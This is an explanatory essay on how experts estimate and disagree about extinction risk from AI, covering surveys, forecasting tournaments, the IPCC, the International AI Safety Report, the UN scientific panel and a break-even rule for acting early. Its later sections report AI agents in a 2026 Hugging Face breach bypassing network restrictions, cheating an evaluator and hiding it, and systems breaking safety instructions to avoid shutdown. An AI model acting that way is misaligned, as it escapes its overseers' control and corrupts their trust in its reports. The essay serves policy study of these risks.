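Wording alone can change people's estimates enormously. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another. The versions offered different example probabilities, and one asked for odds instead of percentages. Wording may affect experts less, but few people have practice telling a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

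Some critics think the AI Impacts survey's questions push people towards high estimates of the risk. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. Roughly one in seven of the approximately 20,000 researchers invited answered. If researchers who share Dietterich's objection tend to decline, the results overstate the field's concern by an unknown amount.

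Survey answers can be misreported even when the question is well worded. LEAP panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the results as the experts' own probabilities for each scenario, then revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) challenged this. The two can differ, because an expert who is certain of rapid progress may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it moderate. This matters for extinction risk because, without a sound probability for each scenario, nobody can combine the 2% and the 10% into one overall estimate.

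Estimates also depend on the time horizon. In the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' median rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. The AI Impacts question had no deadline, so two researchers with the same expectations for this century could give different answers.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. People who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, but the Harvard question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, which may explain some of the gap.

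To look for the reasons behind such differences, Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning. The 111 who replied, about two thirds of them academics, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

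| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents agreed most on the last row, where 77% of them all thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that people overstate those risks. Field also found that the least worried knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. He concludes that explaining the concepts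 better should come first. But people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Safety researchers were also only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

Forecasters also start from different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, and adjust it for the case at hand. This makes extinction look very unlikely, because the world normally changes slowly and people have coped with dangerous technologies before. Worried experts tend to start from an argument about how AI in particular could escape control. However, Rosenberg and colleagues found that these experts have a base rate too: the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. We cannot tell from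 history which comparison fits AI.

Experts disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, as the LEAP scenarios show. The rest of the disagreement has more to do with what they expect to happen once AI is powerful. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die, while others doubted that society would adapt in time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all topics. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

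### Delphi panels and forecasting tournaments

The Delphi method is the most established way of bringing experts' views closer together. An organiser sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer anonymously. The organiser then shows everyone a summary of the answers, and each expert may revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can change their minds without embarrassment.

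*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024, on subjects including health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. It lists long schedules and experts who drop out among the method's traditional problems. A worse problem for extinction risk is that experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike being outliers, and no outcome will arrive in time to show which.

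Forecasting tournaments add a penalty for being wrong by scoring participants' numerical probabilities once the answers are known. This works well for elections, but no one would be alive to reward a correct forecast of extinction. For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

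The tournament's organisers put experts and superforecasters into teams and paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead both groups to good shared predictions. But after months of debate, the two groups had barely changed each other's views.

The tournament also did not establish whose forecasts to trust. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This error is a stronger reason to discount their forecasts of AI progress than their estimates of the danger, because the two groups had often agreed about short-term progress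 and still disagreed about extinction.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and they agree in advance which findings would make each side reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in April and May 2023. It published the full report in 2024 and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

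The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The opposing group was 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had suggested many of them. All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

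For eight weeks the participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each met an opponent on a video call. The pair had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which the project defined as events observable by about 2030 that would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

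| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Debate accounted for little of even this small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

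In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding does not explain the result either. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is extremely hard, and that the case for danger was almost entirely theoretical. The concerned side answered that survival also requires many things to go right, that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem), and that competition makes companies careless.

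The question expected to bring the sceptics and the concerned closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If it or a similar group did find this, the sceptics would worry more, because they gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If not, the concerned would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

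A consistent forecaster's estimate of extinction risk today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later being at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux, a question whose answer would change a forecaster's estimate substantially, with a sceptic at 1% who thinks some event is 20% likely. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The weighted average is still 1%, and even the higher figure is far below an estimate of 20%.

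Many other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics watched for new lethal technologies and for AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated in public, hardly mattered to either group. But both said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

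The two groups' estimates were closer when the organisers widened the question. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both groups were also about 90% confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The groups therefore disagree largely about how much time people will have to respond.

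This result counts against Field's hope that explaining the concepts will make sceptics worry. These sceptics read the standard case for concern, questioned specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, yet their forecasts moved by 0.02 percentage points. The result is much weaker evidence about experts in general, because there were only 22 participants and the institute chose them for their strong disagreement. Both sides also named facts that would change their views, so the result doesn't show that they would ignore new facts. People often keep their views in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covered such projects across research fields, only about 34% of participants reported a change of belief, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

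Experts seem to change their estimates more readily when the question is narrower. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. The researchers then tested AI models and found that the models already matched the virologists, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. An epidemic of that size is nowhere near extinction, but the experts could tie their estimates to a measurable ability and a practical remedy.

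### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Some sceptics object to the probability estimates themselves. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability hides this. He gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, that person might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four, so the true probability could be between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower bound Belief and the upper bound Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

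Two experts who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% may hold very different views. One may be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that none will come. The other may have almost no evidence either way, say 0.1% for and 0.3% against, which gives the same ratio of one to three. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask every expert how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

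The forecasting record gives his side more support. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has shown that the skill extends to an unprecedented event decades away.

Defenders of the estimates concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability of doom is available, but considers experts' subjective estimates useful to governments setting priorities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more modest case in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that both groups may be wrong, but that it is much harder to discuss where people disagree without a reference set of numbers.

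The estimates seem more useful for locating a disagreement than for measuring the danger. This is consistent with Lohn's proposal, since he wants more numbers from each expert. An expert who gives a low number may still be concerned. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so it is unclear how closely people must agree on the probability to reach a decision.

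### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed estimates

Two of the most relevant surveys closed too early to show whether the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents changed experts' views. LEAP's risk questions closed on 10 June, and the institute that runs it planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, 61% of whom put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that the loss-of-control incidents all came after the survey had closed and that she was sure they would have influenced the results, though this is an informed guess.

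Later sources are mostly statements by individuals. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible" if people did not act, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* had already listed Christiano at 46% in 2025, so his statement suggests that he expects the danger sooner, not necessarily that he thinks it more likely overall.

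Two broader surveys from the autumn suggest concern but do not show a change. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a US poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll followed public warnings from industry figures as well as the breach, so the breach alone may not explain the result. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy view that people can hold for reasons other than extinction.

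The breach resembles the real demonstrations that sceptics asked for in 2023, but it doesn't meet their crux, which was about AI that copies itself, acquires resources and avoids shutdown. Even an event that fully met the crux might not end the disagreement, since it would raise one sceptic's estimate only from 1% to 3.37%. Asking the same 22 people the original question again would be a better test than any of the statements made since July.

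## Scientific panels that report to governments

Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI range from zero to near certainty, so governments cannot decide what to do from the estimates alone. They therefore ask panels of scientists to review the evidence and write a single text on what is known and where experts disagree. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. AI has two official counterparts, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both give governments much less say over the wording than the IPCC does.

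### From many opinions to one text

Every panel goes through roughly the same steps. Someone selects the members, the members draft a text from published research, reviewers comment on it, and someone approves the final version. The panel also has to decide how to handle disagreement.

Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, roughly where the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended up. The average, about 10%, would be nobody's estimate. The panel could print both figures with the reasons for each, though politicians would probably quote whichever one suited them. It could leave out the numbers and write that experts disagree. Or it could state only what everyone accepts, for example that nobody can yet guarantee control over much more capable systems. That statement is useful, but a minister could not tell from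 it whether the panel was alarmed or merely careful.

Choosing members is a different problem, which Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) described in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* as balancing rigor and legitimacy. Most people who have worked on frontier models live in a few countries and work for a few companies. A panel of only these people would know the subject best, but much of the world would have little reason to trust it.

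### The IPCC

Governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses from the nominees. The authors assess existing research and do no new experiments. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

The authors also draft a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the member governments review it line by line, with authors in the room, and approve it by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. The authors have some protection because the summary must stay consistent with the full report, which governments accept without editing line by line. If delegates cannot settle a dispute, a government can ask to have its differing view recorded. The authors use fixed terms for scientific uncertainty.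 "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

Governments that approve a report line by line find it awkward to disown it later. At the IPCC's 1995 meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording on whether people were changing the climate. Delegates settled on a "discernible" human influence, a weak adjective but one that the oil exporters accepted.

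When governments must approve a summary line by line, they can remove much of its content. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained after a 2014 meeting in Berlin that delegates had cut almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject because they would only approve what made no government uncomfortable. The full chapter kept the material, but far fewer people read the chapters. An AI panel that needed Washington and Beijing to approve every line would probably have the same trouble with any passage about the AI race between them.

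The process is also slow. The 2021 volume took about three years from the authors' first meeting to approval. The UN's AI panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow 35-fold to 500-fold in three years, so the summary would describe systems no longer in use.

### The International AI Safety Report

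Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 backed a scientific report on advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The interim edition, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had its secretariat in the UK's AI Safety Institute. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but no government approves the text. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the chair takes final responsibility for it.

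The International AI Safety Report deals with dissent by describing it. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the 2025 edition as finding that opinion on loss of control varies "greatly". Bengio told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the 100 experts involved disagreed about when AI would surpass people and which scenarios to expect. The 2026 edition also sets out the conditions under which people could lose control, then notes that experts disagree about whether this is plausible. Being listed as a contributor therefore doesn't show what someone thinks about extinction risk.

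This design allows a new edition every year. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents, which can use credentials and the internet for long periods, as a key emerging risk when he presented the 2026 edition in February. The breach of Hugging Face became public five months later. But because the chair has the final say, a government that dislikes the conclusions can attribute them to Bengio, whose worries about AI are well known.

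### The UN panel and resolution 79/325

In 2024 a group of UN advisers called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), creating such a panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No state asked for a vote, so the resolution passed by consensus.

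The resolution created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report, with shorter thematic briefs in between. The resolution did not copy the IPCC's approval procedure. It also limits the panel to the non-military domain, which excludes the AI programmes that rival states may find most threatening.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's digital office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed them, according to Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members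 each.

The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026, because the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports and managing differences of opinion, and to publish them.

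| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the scientists | An elected bureau, from nominations | The chair selects writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints |
| How dissent appears | In the text; a government can have its view recorded | In the text | In the text; no member has to endorse every point |
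| Who approves the final words | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers and the chair | The panel |
| How often it reports | Every six or seven years | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between |

Governments control who sits on the UN panel but not what it writes. Neither the United States nor China can delete any of the panel's text, but the United States, which voted against appointing the members, has not accepted any of it.

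### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the report reflects "a broad consensus among its members" and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Consensus here means general agreement, so a member who disagrees with a passage can still sign.

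The members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. They wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

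The report describes disagreement about AI's economic effects more precisely than disagreement about loss of control. It gives both a forecast in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. Its main passage on loss of control contains no comparable range, only the argument that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act. Economists have published models with conflicting numbers that a panel can compare, while the numbers for loss of control are mostly personal judgements.

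Much of the report covers subjects unrelated to extinction, including health care, farming, jobs, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. This breadth helps explain the support from developing countries, for whom unequal access to AI is a more immediate concern. It also means that readers have to search for the passages on existential risk.

The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and its members sometimes struggled with that limit. They called AI agents "a step change that demands action" and described a UN platform for continuous dialogue as a promising option. They also repeatedly cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including for its warning that evidence may arrive too late to act on. Bengio leads both projects, so governments should not treat agreement between them as two independent findings.

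### The brief of 21 September

The panel's first thematic brief covered the breach of Hugging Face. The members used disclosures from both companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. They published the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, in time for the gathering of world leaders in New York.

Between May and July, AI agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no person directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats this as established in its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It treats as a separate question whether the same mechanisms in more capable agents would one day lead to a severe loss of control. According to the brief's page, it estimates neither the probability nor the timing of such an outcome.

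In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel did not predict whether a severe loss of control would happen, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in charge. People often make that mistake when experts decline to give a number. An engineer who can't say whether a bridge will hold has not shown that it is safe to cross. The panel's wording allows members who think catastrophe is unlikely and members who think it is probable to sign the same statement, since both accept that the people who stopped these agents might fail against more capable ones.

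The immediate lesson the panel drew from the breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Instead of making recommendations, the panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and other fields manage danger, for example through incident reporting.

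In public the members sounded less united. On the day of the brief, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). She was responding to recent warnings, particularly from a former Anthropic researcher who claimed that AI developers expected the technology to wipe out humanity before 2030. At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can reasonably infer, on which experts still disagree (陈, 2026, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*). Two days later he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and asked for licensing, according to Stanciuc. The brief gives no timing and makes no recommendations, but an ambassador could easily mistake Bengio's views as co-chair for the panel's.

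### Unofficial routes

Scientists can also agree without a mandate from governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023, starting at Ditchley Park in England. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the conveners. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for emergency preparedness agreements between states. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with keeping advanced AI under human control.

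The participants can be this direct because they sign as individuals and no government has to approve the text. Many of them came because they were already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. It is better evidence that people in more than one country share the worry. That matters if the AI race is an assurance game, though a Chinese professor's signature does not commit the Chinese government.

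The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after they are in use. More than 100 participants from 11 countries had met in Singapore that April. The organisers circulated a draft beforehand, based on the International AI Safety Report, and revised it after receiving comments.

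People can agree on such a research agenda whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.1% or 20%, because research into how to monitor an AI system is worth having in either case. The participants also looked for work that rivals could share without giving away an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. However, a research agenda requires almost nothing of its signatories. No company has to delay a model because of it, so the agreement does not show how they would behave if it required a delay.

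### Whether panels understate the danger

The historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues found in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists, particularly in IPCC assessments, had underestimated at least some key effects of warming and had overestimated effects less often. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms such as restraint and moderation, which make it more embarrassing to overstate a danger than to understate it.

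In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, including those in the West Antarctic ice sheet, because the IPCC thought that published research gave it no basis for an estimate. The decision was defensible and the IPCC disclosed it in the report, but readers remember a range better than a note on what it excludes.

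An AI panel could make a similar omission by leaving out a probability of catastrophe. The UN members guarded against this by warning that uncertainty was not a reason for reassurance. Past forecasts of the pace of AI progress have also tended to be too conservative. According to the preliminary report, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. If Brysse and colleagues are right that the bias comes from scientists' own habits, moving final approval from governments to scientists would not remove it.

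The record of climate panels is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because researchers could eventually compare sea-level forecasts with measured sea levels. Nobody can check extinction forecasts that way, so a panel might never learn that it had exaggerated the danger. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the September brief exaggerated. It says the brief elevated abstract risks of losing control and sidelined corporate liability, treating a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery.

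The panel named the neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so it is an exaggeration to say that it overlooked the company's conduct. But its emphasis matters, because courts and regulators already know how to deal with a breach caused mainly by negligence, while even a careful company may be unable to prevent another one if the main cause was misalignment. Both could have contributed, since a badly secured test can also contain agents with the wrong goals.

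### Conflicts of interest

When it released the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) described the panel's members as "independent of any government, company or institution". Barral's job at Google DeepMind is hard to reconcile with that description, because Google builds frontier models. Minkara says members come from the private sector and government, among other places. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member also concerned independence.

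The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it has assessed. The preliminary report lists as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private body, the Omidyar Network Fund.

The UN's safeguards mainly protect the panel from outside direction. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. But a member's investments or career interests could still bias their judgment without any instructions. The panel's structure protects better against this, because one person among 40 has limited influence, and a single conflicted member cannot hold up a finding since the members do not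 all have to endorse every sentence.

Excluding everyone with a link to the industry would also have drawbacks. The panel notes that developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. Even without industry members, it would have had to rely on companies' disclosures for the September brief. Publishing each member's interests and the panel's working procedures would let outsiders judge for themselves. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their main concerns.

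### Why agreement among scientists may change little

When the preliminary report came out, Guterres told governments not to wait, saying "We can no longer say we did not know," according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The IPCC's history suggests that many will wait anyway. It published its first report in 1990, and by its own figures greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in that year. The first report helped to prepare the 1992 climate convention, and nobody can say how much higher emissions would have been without the IPCC, but its scientific findings did not resolve the political disagreements.

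The gap on AI opened the day after the September brief, when President Trump rejected global regulation in his speech to the General Assembly. On 23 September, Bengio spoke at a Security Council meeting that Stanciuc reports was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The panel's work had reached the Council, where the United States, which had voted against the panel, holds a veto.

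Evidence helps most when governments hold back because they are unsure of the facts, and much less when a government already fears AI but expects its rival to race. Barrett's threshold experiments suggest one exception, since a panel that could narrow down where the danger begins might change the incentive to race.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is far from locating such a threshold. It can start by collecting reports of incidents because, as it notes, no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. The panel says its next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. It has not promised a date by which it will know whether people can keep control of more capable AI.

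## Acting before the evidence is settled

A government that refuses to act until scientists are certain about the danger cannot know how long it will wait, and if the danger grows in the meantime, its caution becomes decision paralysis.

### The evidence dilemma

AI sometimes advances so quickly that policymakers have to weigh its benefits and risks before much scientific evidence exists, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the "evidence dilemma". If they wait for more evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. But acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

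*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) presented lawmakers with the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is settled. In September, California enacted SB 53, which mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Such a law is worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, because it costs little and produces evidence.

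A demand for evidence can also be a delaying tactic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when the rhetoric of evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry. These precedents show how people can misuse a reasonable standard, but they are weak evidence about AI. Researchers had counted deaths from smoking by 1965, but there are no deaths to count from a loss of control over AI that has not happened. The paper recommends that regulators start by making the risks easier to study and proposes 15 goals for doing so.

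Waiting does not guarantee that evidence will become public, either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

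### A break-even rule

People can sometimes decide without settling how likely the danger is. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, and h the chance that it strikes within a year if it is real and nobody takes precautions. Let L be the loss if it strikes, and c the cost of a year's precaution, in the same units. Going without the precaution for a year costs p × h × L on average, so acting now is better when

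p × h × L > c.

Dividing both sides by h × L gives the break-even value, p = c / (h × L). If h is 0.05, L is 1,000 and c is 2, the break-even p is 2/50, or 4%. Someone who thinks the threat is 5% likely to be real expects to lose 2.5 by waiting a year, and someone who thinks it is 90% likely expects to lose 45. Both losses are greater than c, so both people can support the precaution.

Their agreement depends on the precaution's cost and effectiveness. If it cost 10, the break-even p would be 20% and they would disagree. They would also disagree if it kept its original cost but only halved the risk, because the break-even p would rise to 8%.

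Most published estimates of extinction risk cannot be used as p, because they already include a judgement about timing. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and spreads it evenly over the remaining 74 years puts the risk at about 0.07% a year. With L at 1,000, the expected loss from waiting a year is then 0.7, less than the cost of the precaution. If the same 5% is spread evenly over the next decade instead, the expected loss is 5. Two experts who give the same estimate can therefore disagree about whether to act this year.

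### Where the rule is fragile

Nobody knows h. The table shows how much the break-even p depends on it when a year's precaution costs 2.

| Chance of striking within the year, if real | Break-even p if L is 1,000 | Break-even p if L is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1% | Never worth it | 20% |

Uncertainty about h does not by itself justify waiting. If h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, its average is just over 5%, and the precaution is worth taking at about the same p as before. But the average is only as good as the guesses behind it, which can change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the team member who expected the fastest progress gave such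 an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast is about a capability, not a catastrophe, but anyone who thinks that such a system could escape control should also raise h.

If extinction is infinitely bad, L has no limit and any p above zero justifies any finite cost. The rule then supports precautions against every threat that anyone can imagine. It can even support opposite measures, because there is some tiny chance that AI will kill everyone and some tiny chance that only AI could stop a pandemic that would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, avoids the infinite sums. That makes the two dangers comparable, but people still have to estimate both probabilities.

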